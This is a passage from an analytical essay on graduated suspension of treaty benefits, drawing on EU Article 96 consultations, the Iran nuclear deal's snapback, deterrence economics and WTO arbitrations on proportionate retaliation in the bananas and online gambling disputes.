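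Consultations could also end without any cut. After a coup in Guinea-Bissau in September 2003, the new authorities agreed to hold elections, improve public finances, restore an independent judiciary and return the army to civilian control. The EU suspended nothing and released extra money for the transition (Mbangu 2005, *Recent Cases of Article 96 Consultations*). The country was extremely poor and had recently emerged from conflict, so a suspension could have weakened the government expected to carry out the reforms.

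### The Central African Republic

On 15 March 2003 General François Bozizé seized power in the Central African Republic, suspended the constitution and dissolved parliament. The EU opened consultations in Brussels on 12 June. The transitional government promised to restore constitutional rule, set a timetable for elections, reform the security forces and pay public salaries regularly. A three-month dialogue followed in Bangui, the capital, where a local committee tracked progress with a scoreboard and monthly reports, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)629* (2003).

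The government had paid salaries, with some delays, and adopted a plan for public finances. But it had done little to prepare the elections, and soldiers were still committing abuses. The EU therefore imposed a partial suspension on 24 November and set conditions for restoring or adding aid. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión del Consejo de 24 de noviembre de 2003* (2003) contains the terms.

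| Benefit | Treatment from November 2003 | Condition for more |
|---|---|---|
| Health and direct support for the population | Continued | None |
| Support for peacekeeping and security | Under consideration | A clear disarmament policy and an outline of army reform |
| Macroeconomic support | Suspended | An election plan, respect for human rights and a public finance programme, alongside an International Monetary Fund programme |
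| A major road and Bangui's streets | Suspended | Elections and the return of democracy and the rule of law |

In an unusually precise threat, the EU also reserved the right to reduce the country's ninth EDF allocation by 20% a year from the end of the consultations if the government broke its commitments. Portela describes this reduction as part of the suspension, but the decision imposed only a partial suspension at once and made the annual reduction conditional.

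Annual reductions give a government a clear reason not to delay, but the decision's wording left important points open. It did not specify whether each cut was a percentage of the original allocation or of what remained. If an allocation of €100 million is cut by 20% a year, the first method leaves €60 million after two years and nothing after five, while the second leaves €64 million after two years and about €33 million after five. The decision also did not state how many broken commitments would trigger a reduction, or whether a six-month delay would reduce the allocation by half as much as a one-year delay.

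The difference would have been small in this case because the measures applied only until 30 June 2005. The country held presidential elections in March 2005 and legislative elections in May, and the EU resumed full cooperation on 1 July. An expiry date also means that a cut lapses unless the Council decides to extend it.

Mbangu reports that critics in the Central African Republic complained that the EU had acted too late. They thought it should have taken measures against the previous government, whose violations were already visible before the coup. Some EU officials thought that budget support from international lenders might have prevented the coup. By the time consultations began, the EU was asking a nearly bankrupt transitional government to reform its army, finances, courts and elections all at once. If the EU had used Article 96 earlier, it might have been able to ask for fewer reforms.

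### Togo's request

Togo had little to lose by entering consultations, because the EU had already partly suspended its aid in 1993 after a flawed election and confirmed the suspension in 1998 after another. President Gnassingbé Eyadéma, in power since 1967, won a disputed election again in June 2003. That October his prime minister, Koffi Sama, went to Brussels to press for consultations, and other ACP governments encouraged the move. The EU released €9.5 million for an environmental plan as a sign of good faith, then sent a formal invitation on 31 March 2004.

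Togo's aid had been suspended for ten years, and it wanted consultations because they could produce a list, with dates, of what the EU wanted it to do to get the aid back. The two sides met on 14 April and agreed on 22 commitments. Togo promised to free political prisoners, stop torture, guarantee the freedom of political parties and hold local elections within twelve months. The EU had wanted a fixed date for parliamentary elections, but Togo argued that its administration was too weak to meet one. The EU accepted elections "as soon as possible", under a new electoral code due within six months.

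That November the EU linked Togo's ninth EDF allocation to acceptable electoral arrangements and a date for parliamentary elections. Full cooperation would follow free and fair elections. The political emergency that followed Eyadéma's death in February 2005 disrupted the timetable. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 November 2006 amending Decision 2004/793/EC* (2006) extended the monitoring from 24 to 36 months. It also released the ninth EDF money, since Togo now had electoral rules and had announced an election for June 2007. Portela dates the full resumption of aid to 2006, but the decision kept some measures in force for another year.

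Togo's case suggests that consultations can be useful after a cut as well as before one. If only the supplier can open talks, a suspended state that wants to comply may have to lobby for months just to learn the terms for restoring its benefits. A ladder could let the suspended state demand talks. Article 96 gives it that right only after measures taken in cases of special urgency, though under Annex VII dialogue should also help suspended states return to normal relations.

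### Haiti and the complaint about one-sidedness

Article 96 applies to both sides. An ACP state could in principle accuse the EU of a violation and take measures against it, but it had no aid to withhold. Bradley, an ACP Secretariat official writing in a personal capacity, reported that ACP states saw the article as potentially punitive and unilaterally applied. *When Agreement Breaks Down, What Next?*, from the Maastricht policy institute ECDPM, points out that most of the article is about further discussion, which makes the controversy surprising at first. Haiti's case helps explain the controversy.

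Haiti held elections in May and July 2000. Observers from the Organisation of American States (OAS) found fraud and an illegal method of deciding who had won seats in the Senate. The EU met Haitian representatives in Brussels on 26 September. On 29 January 2001, it decided to withhold €44.4 million from the eighth European Development Fund (EDF) and suspend direct budget aid and food security funding. It redirected other money to projects that directly helped Haitians and held back notification of Haiti's allocation from the ninth EDF.

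Haiti's government called the decision "premature and precipitate". According to Mbadinga, the ACP Secretariat objected that the parties had held only one formal meeting. EU representatives had held further discussions in Haiti without notifying the government beforehand, so the Secretariat did not accept these as consultations. ACP members of the joint parliamentary assembly concluded in March that the EU had violated the letter and spirit of the agreement's political dialogue. The assembly wanted clear and transparent criteria for the procedure, according to Agence Europe's *Joint Parliamentary Assembly calls on EU to resume consultation with Haiti*.

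The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision amending Council Decision 2001/131/EC* (2001) defended the cut on the grounds that the Haitian authorities had refused to discuss the election results again despite repeated EU approaches. Almost three years after the cut, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 22 December 2003 amending Decision 2001/131/EC* (2003) told Haiti's government that it was still not upholding democratic principles. The Council added that it was continuing aid that directly benefited the population and had not changed trade preferences. It repealed the measures in October 2005.

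These reasons may justify the cut, but they do not address the complaint about procedure. More meetings might have achieved nothing if Haiti would not discuss the result, and Article 96 allows measures when consultations fail. However, it does not define how much discussion counts as a consultation, so a party can satisfy the time limits with one meeting and four months of waiting.

Bradley presents Annex VII as the ACP states' remedy for such complaints. The longer time limits would not have helped Haiti, since the EU had already waited more than 120 days after the meeting. The new rules on preparation, equal representation and transparency come closer to what the ACP Secretariat wanted, but they still let the EU decide alone whether the talks have failed and which benefits to cut. Portela notes that the EU also judged for itself whether a country had made enough progress to regain its aid.

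Article 98 of the agreement provided for disputes and arbitrators, so Mbadinga's further criticism, that there was no way to challenge the legality of the measures, goes a little too far. Zimbabwe declared a dispute under that article in February 2002 but withdrew it in June 2004. A slow arbitration may do little for a state that needs aid within months, so a suspension clause would probably need a faster form of review.

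### The Samoa Agreement and the EU-UK trade agreement

The EU and the ACP states signed Cotonou's successor, the Samoa Agreement, in November 2023 and began to apply it provisionally in January 2024. Its Article 101 keeps the basic design of consultations on a breach of an essential element, followed by appropriate measures if the consultations fail. The main change is that the treaty now has a common part and separate protocols for Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Article 101 is in the common part, so the same rule still applies to states in all three regions.

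The clause in the EU-UK trade and cooperation agreement (European Union and United Kingdom, 2020) differs more from Article 96. The agreement adds the fight against climate change and the control of weapons of mass destruction to the essential elements. A party that alleges a breach must request an immediate meeting of the Partnership Council, the agreement's joint body. If the two sides find no solution within 30 days of the request, the complaining party may suspend or terminate the agreement "in whole or in part". This wording removes the doubt about partial suspension that Article 44 of the Vienna Convention would otherwise create. As in Cotonou, the measures must be proportionate, with priority for those that least disturb the agreement.

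The procedure is much faster than Cotonou's, but it is harder to start. It requires a "serious and substantial failure" that is exceptional and either threatens peace and security or has international repercussions. An act that materially defeats the object and purpose of the Paris Agreement on climate change always qualifies. This high threshold makes the procedure unsuitable for small breaches, such as a late inventory. The article does not require political dialogue before the request, does not describe suspension as a last resort, and does not require the party that took measures to lift them once the breach ends.

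The next article in the same agreement covers serious economic, societal or environmental difficulties in a sector or region, and has more safeguards. A party must normally give a month's notice before it takes protective measures, and must limit their scope and duration to what is strictly necessary. If the measures upset the balance of the agreement, the other party may respond with proportionate measures of its own. Either party may challenge the other's measures before an arbitration tribunal, a right that the essential elements article does not itself provide.

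## When partial cuts deter better than total ones

A government thinking of breaking a treaty has to consider both the size of the penalty and the chance that its partners will impose it. A small cut in benefits can therefore deter more than a large one if partners are more likely to impose it. The economist Gary Becker based his 1968 theory of crime on the same two factors.

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty's benefits are worth 100 a year to a state. The supplier threatens to stop all of them for a year after a breach, but the step is so drastic that it would follow through only one time in ten. The state's expected loss is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If the supplier instead threatens to stop only 30% of the benefits, and would follow through eight times in ten, the expected loss is 0.8 × 30, or 24. A state that stood to gain 15 from the breach would risk the total cut but not the partial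 one.

A 30% cut deters better than a total one only if it is more than 3.3 times as likely, so in this example the supplier must be willing to make it more than one time in three. That is plausible, because a total cut would also lose the supplier sales, influence and perhaps an ally, and in the EU it needed a unanimous vote. But the European record is not enough to estimate the real probabilities, because it covers only the breaches the EU acted on and leaves out the ones it ignored.

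Becker pointed out that a government can save on policing by raising fines, since a heavier fine makes up for a lower chance of conviction. A supplier of treaty benefits can't rely on this tradeoff, because its partners may be less willing to impose larger penalties.

A suspension ladder can keep the total cut as its last step. Suppose that, after making the 30% cut, the supplier would withdraw the remaining 70% one time in ten if the breach continued. That would add 0.8 × 0.1 × 70, or 5.6, to the expected loss of a state that persisted, bringing it to 29.6.

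### Keeping something in reserve

A partial cut also helps deter the next breach, because the violator still has benefits to lose. The economist George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. Economists call the extra deterrent against a worse offence marginal deterrence.

If the supplier in the reactor fuel example withdraws all benefits over a late inventory, its partner has nothing more to lose by hiding a second building. If the supplier withdraws only 30%, the partner still has benefits worth 70. If hiding the building would then lead the supplier to withdraw another 40 with probability 0.8, the partner's expected loss from hiding it is 32.

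The drawback is that light penalties for small breaches make some small breaches worthwhile. Mookherjee and Png accept this in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994), which analyses enforcement against people who can choose how harmful an act to commit. They conclude that the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm for less harmful acts, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For the inventory, that could mean a few days' grace before any step applies.

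### Mistaken accusations

A state that has complied may lose benefits because an instrument was faulty or an inspector misread a document. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a similar problem among firms in a cartel. Each firm has promised to limit its output but can see only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival is cheating or merely that demand is weak. The firms can sustain the cartel by responding to any very low price with a price war of limited length and then cooperating again.

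In this equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms can't avoid them by forgiving every low price, because cheating would then be profitable. Similarly, a treaty with imperfect monitoring can't deter cheating without sometimes cutting benefits by mistake. The price wars in the model are temporary but not graduated, so the model supports restoring benefits more directly than it supports cutting them in portions.

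A permanent penalty, which game theorists call a grim trigger, does much worse because one apparent violation ends cooperation for good. Suppose each quarterly check has a 2% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant state. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 55% (1 − 0.98^40), so the treaty would probably collapse within a decade even if every state complied.

A partial cut limits the damage from any one mistake to 30 instead of 100, but it does not necessarily lower the average damage. With the earlier probabilities, an innocent state that is accused loses an expected 24 under the partial threat and only 10 under the total one, because the supplier rarely carries out the total threat. An innocent state gains from the smaller cut mainly because it avoids the worst outcome and has time to clear its name while most of the treaty still operates. Consultation before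 the cut matters for the same reason. Stigler noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime, since people who may be punished anyway have less to lose by offending.

Cutting benefits in steps also helps separate mistakes from real violations. If inspectors catch a persistent violator in 80% of quarters and wrongly accuse a compliant state in 2%, the chance of accusations in two successive quarters is 64% for the violator and 0.04% for the compliant state. A supplier that reserves its larger cuts for the second accusation will seldom impose them on an innocent state. This assumes that the errors are independent. A badly calibrated instrument could produce the same false reading every quarter, so the second check should use different equipment or evidence.

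### Where the argument fails

A partial cut cannot deter a breach that is worth more to the state than the benefits it would lose. If hiding a building is worth 40, a 30% cut fails even if it is certain. The supplier can make the cut larger, but beyond some point its threat becomes less believable, and it may have too little to withhold. In 2007, for example, the IAEA's nuclear aid was worth far less to Iran than enrichment.

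Another weakness of partial cuts is that the losses build up slowly. If benefits are worth 100 a year, a 30% cut takes away only 2.5 a month. A state that needs two months to copy a restricted design, and then complies and gets its benefits back, has lost 5 and kept a design that no later step can take away.

The usual fix for grave breaches is to let the supplier skip steps, as Cotonou's "special urgency" procedure did. The treaty should name the acts that qualify, or the supplier will be tempted to call every breach grave. But skipping steps brings back the large cut that suppliers hesitate to make, so this is only a partial fix. Where one quick act would do permanent harm, it is probably safer to withhold the dangerous item from the start than to rely on a later penalty.

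A state can also keep each violation just below the next trigger. If the supplier acts only when an inventory is more than 30 days late, its partner can deliver all four of a year's inventories 29 days late, for a total of 116 days of delay, without losing any benefits.

Cumulative counting closes this gap. If the limit is sixty days of delay in any twelve months, the partner crosses it in the third quarter. The review *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) gives the general form S = f(n), where the sanction S in each period increases with n, the number of earlier periods in which the player defected. This formula counts a one-day delay and a hidden building equally, so a treaty would need to give more serious breaches more weight.

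Marks also have to expire. With a 2% error rate, a compliant state has a 55% chance of at least one false mark in ten years. If marks last forever, that state could enter a later dispute already one step up the ladder.

### Ostrom and the laboratory

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for graduated sanctions. She studied communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, and listed the features of those that had lasted. The fifth was that penalties for breaking the rules depended on the seriousness and context of the offence. First penalties were often surprisingly small. An offender who gets a small fine learns that somebody noticed, and the fine reassures the neighbours that they are not the only ones obeying.

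According to *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, such sanctions work better than a grim trigger because they let the group correct a mistake and carry on. But villagers differ from states in ways that matter here. They meet often, can see much of what their neighbours do and would find it hard to leave, whereas a government may hear of a breach months later and can withdraw from a treaty.

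*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory test of the idea. Participants played a common-pool resource game, in which each player gains by taking more from a shared stock but overuse harms the group. They could punish one another under either a strict system or a graduated one, in which the penalty depended on the offender's history. The experimenters imposed the system on some groups and let others choose it.

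In an experiment, Van Klingeren and Buskens found that graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long term. They found only partial evidence that groups do better with a system they have chosen. The long-term result is encouraging for a treaty with quarterly reports, but less so for one in which a single breach could be decisive. The players were punishing their equals, whereas in most benefit treaties one side holds the benefits. The experiment did not test whether a recipient would accept graduated cuts from a supplier as readily as from an equal.

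### Management or enforcement

Some scholars doubt that treaties need much punishment. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states usually keep their commitments, and that most failures are not deliberate. They blamed ambiguous texts, governments that lack the means to comply, and social or economic changes beyond anyone's control. Their remedies were better dispute resolution, technical and financial help, and more transparency. On this view, the right response to the building missing from the inventory is to find out why it was left out, and perhaps to train the people who compile the list.

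Chayes and Chayes also thought sanctions cost too much and mostly hurt weak states. Retaliation could set off "a long echo of alternating retaliations" worse than the original breach, and the supplier might need its partner's help later. But they saw some deterrent value in transparency, because a state that expects to be caught cheating expects to gain less from it.

In reply, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compared treaties to school orchestras in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* An orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music, so its few mistakes don't show that rehearsals are useless. Similarly, states may comply so well because they sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

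They supported this with a model of two states that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. As the agreed tariff cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a 5% cut, the states need only threaten to abandon cooperation for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to abandon it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including a 5% interest rate, but the general relationship is that a more demanding agreement needs a stronger penalty.

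Downs and colleagues required only that the penalty be at least as large as the violator's potential gain. They considered fairness irrelevant to whether the treaty holds. A treaty supplier has less freedom, because the law of countermeasures requires its response to be proportionate to the injury it suffered.

The historical evidence is mixed but mostly favours their view. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, so complying required little restraint. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it. When governments agreed to deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. Members had used authorised sanctions only once under the older trade rules, whereas the World Trade Organization approves retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously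 reject it.

The START treaty is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain because it reduced strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% without a formal penalty. They answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its arsenal anyway, which is plausible but hard to test.

They also dispute that violations are mostly innocent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Vague wording or a lack of shipbuilding skill can't explain these excesses. American officials knew or suspected some of Japan's violations, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding, so transparency alone was not enough.

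A ladder can use both approaches, starting with consultation and technical help and moving to cuts later. The first steps will settle many honest failures, like the training problems behind South Korea's and Egypt's undeclared nuclear work. A state that is cheating on purpose can use the same talks to gain time, so they need a deadline and a cut if they fail. The size of the later cuts should depend on what the treaty demands, because cuts large enough to get inventories submitted on time may be far too small to stop a state from building a weapon.

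### The Iran nuclear deal's snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept the penalty total and tried to make it very likely to be imposed, rather than using a ladder of graduated penalties. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU coordinating.

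The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the Iran nuclear deal and attached its text. Under the deal, a party with a complaint first took it to a joint commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then had another 15 days, and the commission had up to five more to consider the board's opinion. If the party was still dissatisfied and thought the breach was "significant non-performance", it could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", notify the Security Council, or do both.

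Once a notification started the snapback, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If it did not adopt one, the provisions of six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 would return together. The UN's text of the resolution that set up the snapback required the Council's president to submit a draft if no member had done so within ten days.

A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but here it could veto only the continuation of relief. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran, and France or the United Kingdom could restore the sanctions on its own. If each stage ran to its limit without an extension, the process would take 65 days. The complaining party could stop it by reporting during the final 30 days that the issue had been resolved.

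This design removed the veto, which was one reason to doubt that a total penalty would be imposed, but left the other reasons in place. Triggering the penalty would probably end the deal, because Iran had said it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. The Council also had no smaller step available unless it decided otherwise.

### Iran's stepwise reductions

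Iran was the first party to respond in steps. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying, and reimposed its sanctions. On 8 May 2019 Iran announced that it would reduce its commitments every 60 days unless the remaining parties made up for the damage. Erästö recounts in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* that Iran relied on the clauses that let a party stop performing "in whole or in part".

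| Step | Limit that Iran stopped observing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water | On 1 July, 205 kg of enriched uranium against a limit of 202.8 kg; in November, 372.3 kg |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | Enrichment to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Research on advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Several advanced types installed, some of them accumulating enriched uranium |
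| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | Enrichment resumed there |
| January 2020 | Number of centrifuges | Iran said its cooperation with the IAEA would continue |

Iran's first violation exceeded the uranium limit by only about 1%, and Iran left the IAEA's inspections in place throughout. The Iranian government's *I.R. of Iran's Fifth Step Statement on JCPOA Commitments Reduction* (2020) offered to resume its commitments if the sanctions ended and Iran received the deal's benefits. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif called the fifth step "remedial" and all five reversible, according to USIP (2020). Iran could reduce a stockpile or switch off a centrifuge, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from the research.

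Iran's steps had much of the structure of a suspension ladder, with a schedule, growing cuts and a condition for reversal, but they did not bring back the benefits. A stepwise threat can't work if the states under pressure can't meet the demand, and here the pressure fell mainly on the European parties, which could not lift American sanctions. France proposed a credit line to replace lost oil revenue, but the United States would not grant the waiver it required. A European trade channel, meant at first to help Iran sell oil, was limited to goods such as food and medicine and did not operate in 2019.

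By January 2020 Iran also had no operational limits left to abandon under the deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) began the dispute procedure on 14 January. The parties extended the talks nine days later and then indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The deal allowed extensions by consensus, so its tight timetable did not bind the parties once they all preferred to wait.

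### The snapback of 2025

The E3 did not complete a snapback for more than five years after that. By June 2025, Iran had 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the 3.67% limit. The delay fits the prediction that governments hesitate to use a total penalty even when nobody can veto it. But the E3 had other reasons to wait, including the hope of reviving the deal and the United States' earlier withdrawal from it.

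The power to restore the sanctions was also due to end in October 2025, when the resolution would terminate, ten years after the deal took effect. On 28 August the E3 notified the Council. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium.

Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September to restart cooperation. In *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Davenport (2025) reported that the Europeans thought the agreement insufficient because it set no dates for access to the bombed nuclear sites. Iran's foreign minister claimed that he had made progress with France on an extension but that France could not get American approval.

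On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the UN's account. A week later the Council rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for another six months. The old resolutions took effect again on 28 September, and Iran announced that it would suspend the Cairo arrangement but remain in the NPT. The snapback procedure had worked, but using it lost the E3 the modest cooperation that Iran had just offered.

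The economic effect was probably small. Iran was already largely cut off from global markets, and China was buying about 90% of its oil exports, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out. The restored measures mattered more for arms, missiles and nuclear technology. The reversed vote also could not make other governments enforce them. Russia and China called the return of the sanctions legally invalid, and in September 2026 they were still blocking the UN committee meant to oversee them, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

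Military attacks also contributed to what followed the snapback. The bombing of June 2025 had already led Iran to suspend cooperation with inspectors, and American and Israeli strikes began another war in late February 2026. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June 2026, Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports, but by the autumn the talks had stalled. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran was offering to resume inspections only as part of a wider agreement. With all six resolutions back in force, the E3 could no longer threaten to restore them and could only offer to help lift them again.

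A future treaty could keep the reversed vote without restoring all sanctions at once. The Council had adopted its Iran resolutions one by one over four years, so the drafters could have arranged for them to return in the same order, with a separate vote to continue relief at each step. An early violation in 2019 might then have brought back only the nuclear trade restrictions of resolution 1737, with the later measures still in reserve. Russia and China might have resisted those smaller steps too, but the E3 would have had a penalty they could use before the final weeks of a ten-year deal.

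## How to measure a proportionate cut

If the Security Council had restored its Iran sanctions one resolution at a time, someone would still have had to decide how much to restore for each violation. Treaties often call for a "proportionate" response to a breach without specifying what it must be proportionate to. The measure could be the harm to the other party, the gravity of the breach, or the pressure needed to end it.

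### Harm, gravity and pressure

Suppose the state in the reactor fuel example gets benefits worth 100 a year and has deliberately left a building out of its inventory. The supplier's only measurable loss is the 2 it spends on an extra inspection, so a cut based on harm would be 2. A cut based on gravity would instead depend on the importance of the rule and on the state's conduct. Hiding nuclear material breaks one of the treaty's central rules, and the parties might agree that it deserves a cut of up to 40.

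To work out how large a cut is needed, the supplier has to estimate what the state gains by keeping inspectors out. If the state gains 15 a year, it must lose more than 15 a year from the cut. If the state sees only an 80% chance that the supplier will keep the cut in place, the loss must be more than 15 ÷ 0.8, or about 19 a year.

An accident can reverse the order. If a badly packed shipment from the state closes the supplier's port for a week, the harm might be 30, although nobody intended it and the breach is not grave. If the state has already corrected its packing, the supplier doesn't need to apply any pressure.

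Harm is the easiest measure to defend because accountants can check it, but it gives very low figures for breaches that mainly create risk, such as a missing report. Gravity covers those breaches but has no natural unit, so "serious" could mean 10% of the benefits or 60%. Pressure requires guessing another government's motives, and on its own it would justify enormous cuts over trivial breaches if that government were stubborn enough. The law of countermeasures combines all three, since it permits a response only to induce compliance and limits its size by the injury and the gravity of the breach.

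### The World Trade Organization's method

The World Trade Organization (WTO) bases the size of a proportionate cut on harm, and it has an unusually detailed procedure for quantifying that harm. Articles 21 and 22 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding set out what happens after a member loses a case.

1. The losing member gets a "reasonable period" to comply if it cannot do so at once. When an arbitrator sets the period, the guideline is no more than 15 months from the adoption of the ruling.
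2. If the period runs out, the winner can ask for talks on compensation. The loser doesn't have to offer any.
3. If the two sides have not agreed within 20 days of the end of the period, the winner can ask to suspend "concessions or other obligations", such as low tariffs. It should look first in the sector where the violation occurred. It may turn to other sectors under the same agreement if that is not "practicable or effective", and to a different agreement if those sectors won't work either and the circumstances are serious enough.
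4. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators decide whether it is "equivalent" to the winner's loss. They should finish within 60 days of the end of the period, and the winner must wait for their decision, which is final.

The same-sector rule is loose because all goods count as one sector. A member that wins a case about steel can raise tariffs on cheese. The arbitrators are not allowed to examine the nature of the concessions, so the winner chooses its own targets within a sector.

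This procedure also depends on a working appeals court, and the Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that the WTO's Appellate Body still could not function in September 2026. A losing member can therefore appeal "into the void", which stops the ruling from becoming final and prevents the winner from reaching the suspension stage. By then 62 members, covering 60.4% of world trade, had agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead.

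### Bananas: $520 million claimed, $191 million awarded

In the 1990s the EU limited its banana imports and favoured fruit from African, Caribbean and Pacific states. It revised the scheme after losing a WTO case, but the United States argued that the new version still broke the rules and, in January 1999, asked to suspend tariff concessions on $520 million of trade a year. That April, the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million (WTO, *European Communities*, 1999).

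The American losses fell mainly on firms that sold Latin American bananas wholesale in Europe. The arbitrators measured these losses by comparing the real scheme with a counterfactual, an imagined scheme that obeyed the rules. The United States calculated its losses under four counterfactuals and got figures from $326.9 million to $619.8 million. The arbitrators chose their own counterfactual, in which total imports and prices stayed the same but the EU distributed import licences fairly. They then had to estimate only how much more wholesale business American firms would have had, and how much more of the extra profit that licence holders earn when a quota keeps prices high.

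In 1999, the arbitrators in the WTO bananas dispute refused to count the American fertiliser, pesticides and machinery that Latin American growers might have bought as part of the United States' loss. The growers' own governments could claim for the lost banana sales, and if several members claimed for the same loss, their combined cuts could exceed the harm. Ecuador made its own request later that year, for $450 million, according to *European Communities* (2017), a summary of the case. A treaty with several suppliers would need a similar rule. Without one, four suppliers who shared a loss of 20 might each impose a cut of 20.

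The WTO arbitrators agreed with the United States that the purpose of suspension is to induce compliance. But they held that this purpose could not justify a cut larger than the loss, and they found no basis for punitive measures. They also said they would set the level at zero if the United States failed to show any loss.

### Gambling: $3.4 billion claimed, $21 million awarded

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 80,000 people, built an online betting industry that sold mostly to Americans. The United States had promised foreign firms access to its gambling market, and in 2005 the WTO found that its bans on remote betting broke that promise. The bans served to protect public morals, which WTO rules permit, but the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American firms taking remote bets on horse races.

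Antigua claimed $3.443 billion a year. The United States put the loss at $500,000, according to InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round in Online Gambling Fight with U.S.* In the WTO's *United States* (2007), the arbitrators set it at $21 million, or 0.6% of the claim.

The choice of counterfactual explains much of the difference. Antigua assumed that the United States would have complied by opening its whole remote gambling market, while the United States assumed that it would have opened only betting on horse races. A majority of the arbitrators accepted the American version as reasonable, because the earlier ruling rested only on discrimination in horse-race betting. They then made two estimates of Antigua's average yearly loss, one from a consultancy's revenue figures and the other from the number of people the industry employed.

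| Stage of the calculation | From revenue figures | From staff numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue from American customers | $304 million | $196 million |
| After removing losses to competitors | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horse racing only, at 11% of the total | $18 million | $14 million |
| After adding growth in American demand | $23 million | $18 million |

The arbitrators averaged the last two figures and rounded up. They acknowledged that the data were poor, describing themselves as "on shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties". But restricting the estimates to horse racing reduced both by 89%, and no correction to the revenue figures would have reduced them that much.

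One arbitrator dissented on this point, and thought that Antigua could reasonably assume a full opening of the market and that a complainant may choose the reasonable counterfactual with the highest loss. On that view, the need for pressure could influence the choice between plausible estimates of harm, but could not justify a cut above them. This seems a sensible compromise for a treaty, because the state's refusal to comply is why nobody knows what compliance would have looked like.

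### Why an equivalent cut may change nothing

Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that WTO decisions treat inducing compliance as the general purpose of suspension but give more weight to rebalancing when they set its level. The two aims can conflict. If a state gains 50 a year from a breach and its partner loses 20, a cut equal to the partner's loss leaves the violator 30 ahead, so it can accept the cut and continue the breach.

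Suspension also probably does not compensate the injured side. The banana wholesalers would receive nothing from American tariffs on European goods, and American buyers would pay more. The arbitrators in the bananas case told both governments that suspension was in neither's economic interest. Spamann's *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* disputes the common assumption that retaliation rebalances the two sides' concessions at all.

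In the bananas dispute, the $191.4 million award measured the trade the United States had lost, but it limited how much EU trade American retaliation could cover, rather than how much the EU could lose. If a new tariff reduced the covered trade by only a third, the EU would lose about $64 million of sales. A proportionate cut is easier for a supplier of treaty benefits when the benefit is a grant, because the supplier keeps whatever it withholds. If it withholds fuel it would have sold at a profit, it loses money too.

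Antigua's small size added to the problem. It bought nearly half of its imported goods and services from the United States, so higher tariffs would have hurt its own people. It told the arbitrators that all its American imports, worth about $180 million a year, came to less than 0.02% of American exports. By the same measure, $21 million was about 0.002%, and American exporters could easily have found other customers.

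The arbitrators accepted this argument even though Antigua imported about $102 million of American services a year, in principle enough to apply the whole $21 million cut there. Restricting services such as transport could have damaged Antigua's tourism-dependent economy with no noticeable effect on the United States. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend its intellectual property obligations, so that it could sell American music or software without the usual copyright protection, up to $21 million a year. This would harm Antigua much less than a tariff and would affect companies with influence in Washington. The United States objected that it could encourage uncontrolled piracy.

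The threat did not produce a quick settlement. Almost nine years after the decision, the Jamaica Observer (2016) reported that Antigua had not used the award and was still trying to negotiate. A small supplier with a large customer would face the same problem, and would do best to plan to suspend something the customer cannot easily buy elsewhere.

### Cambodia's partial loss of trade preferences

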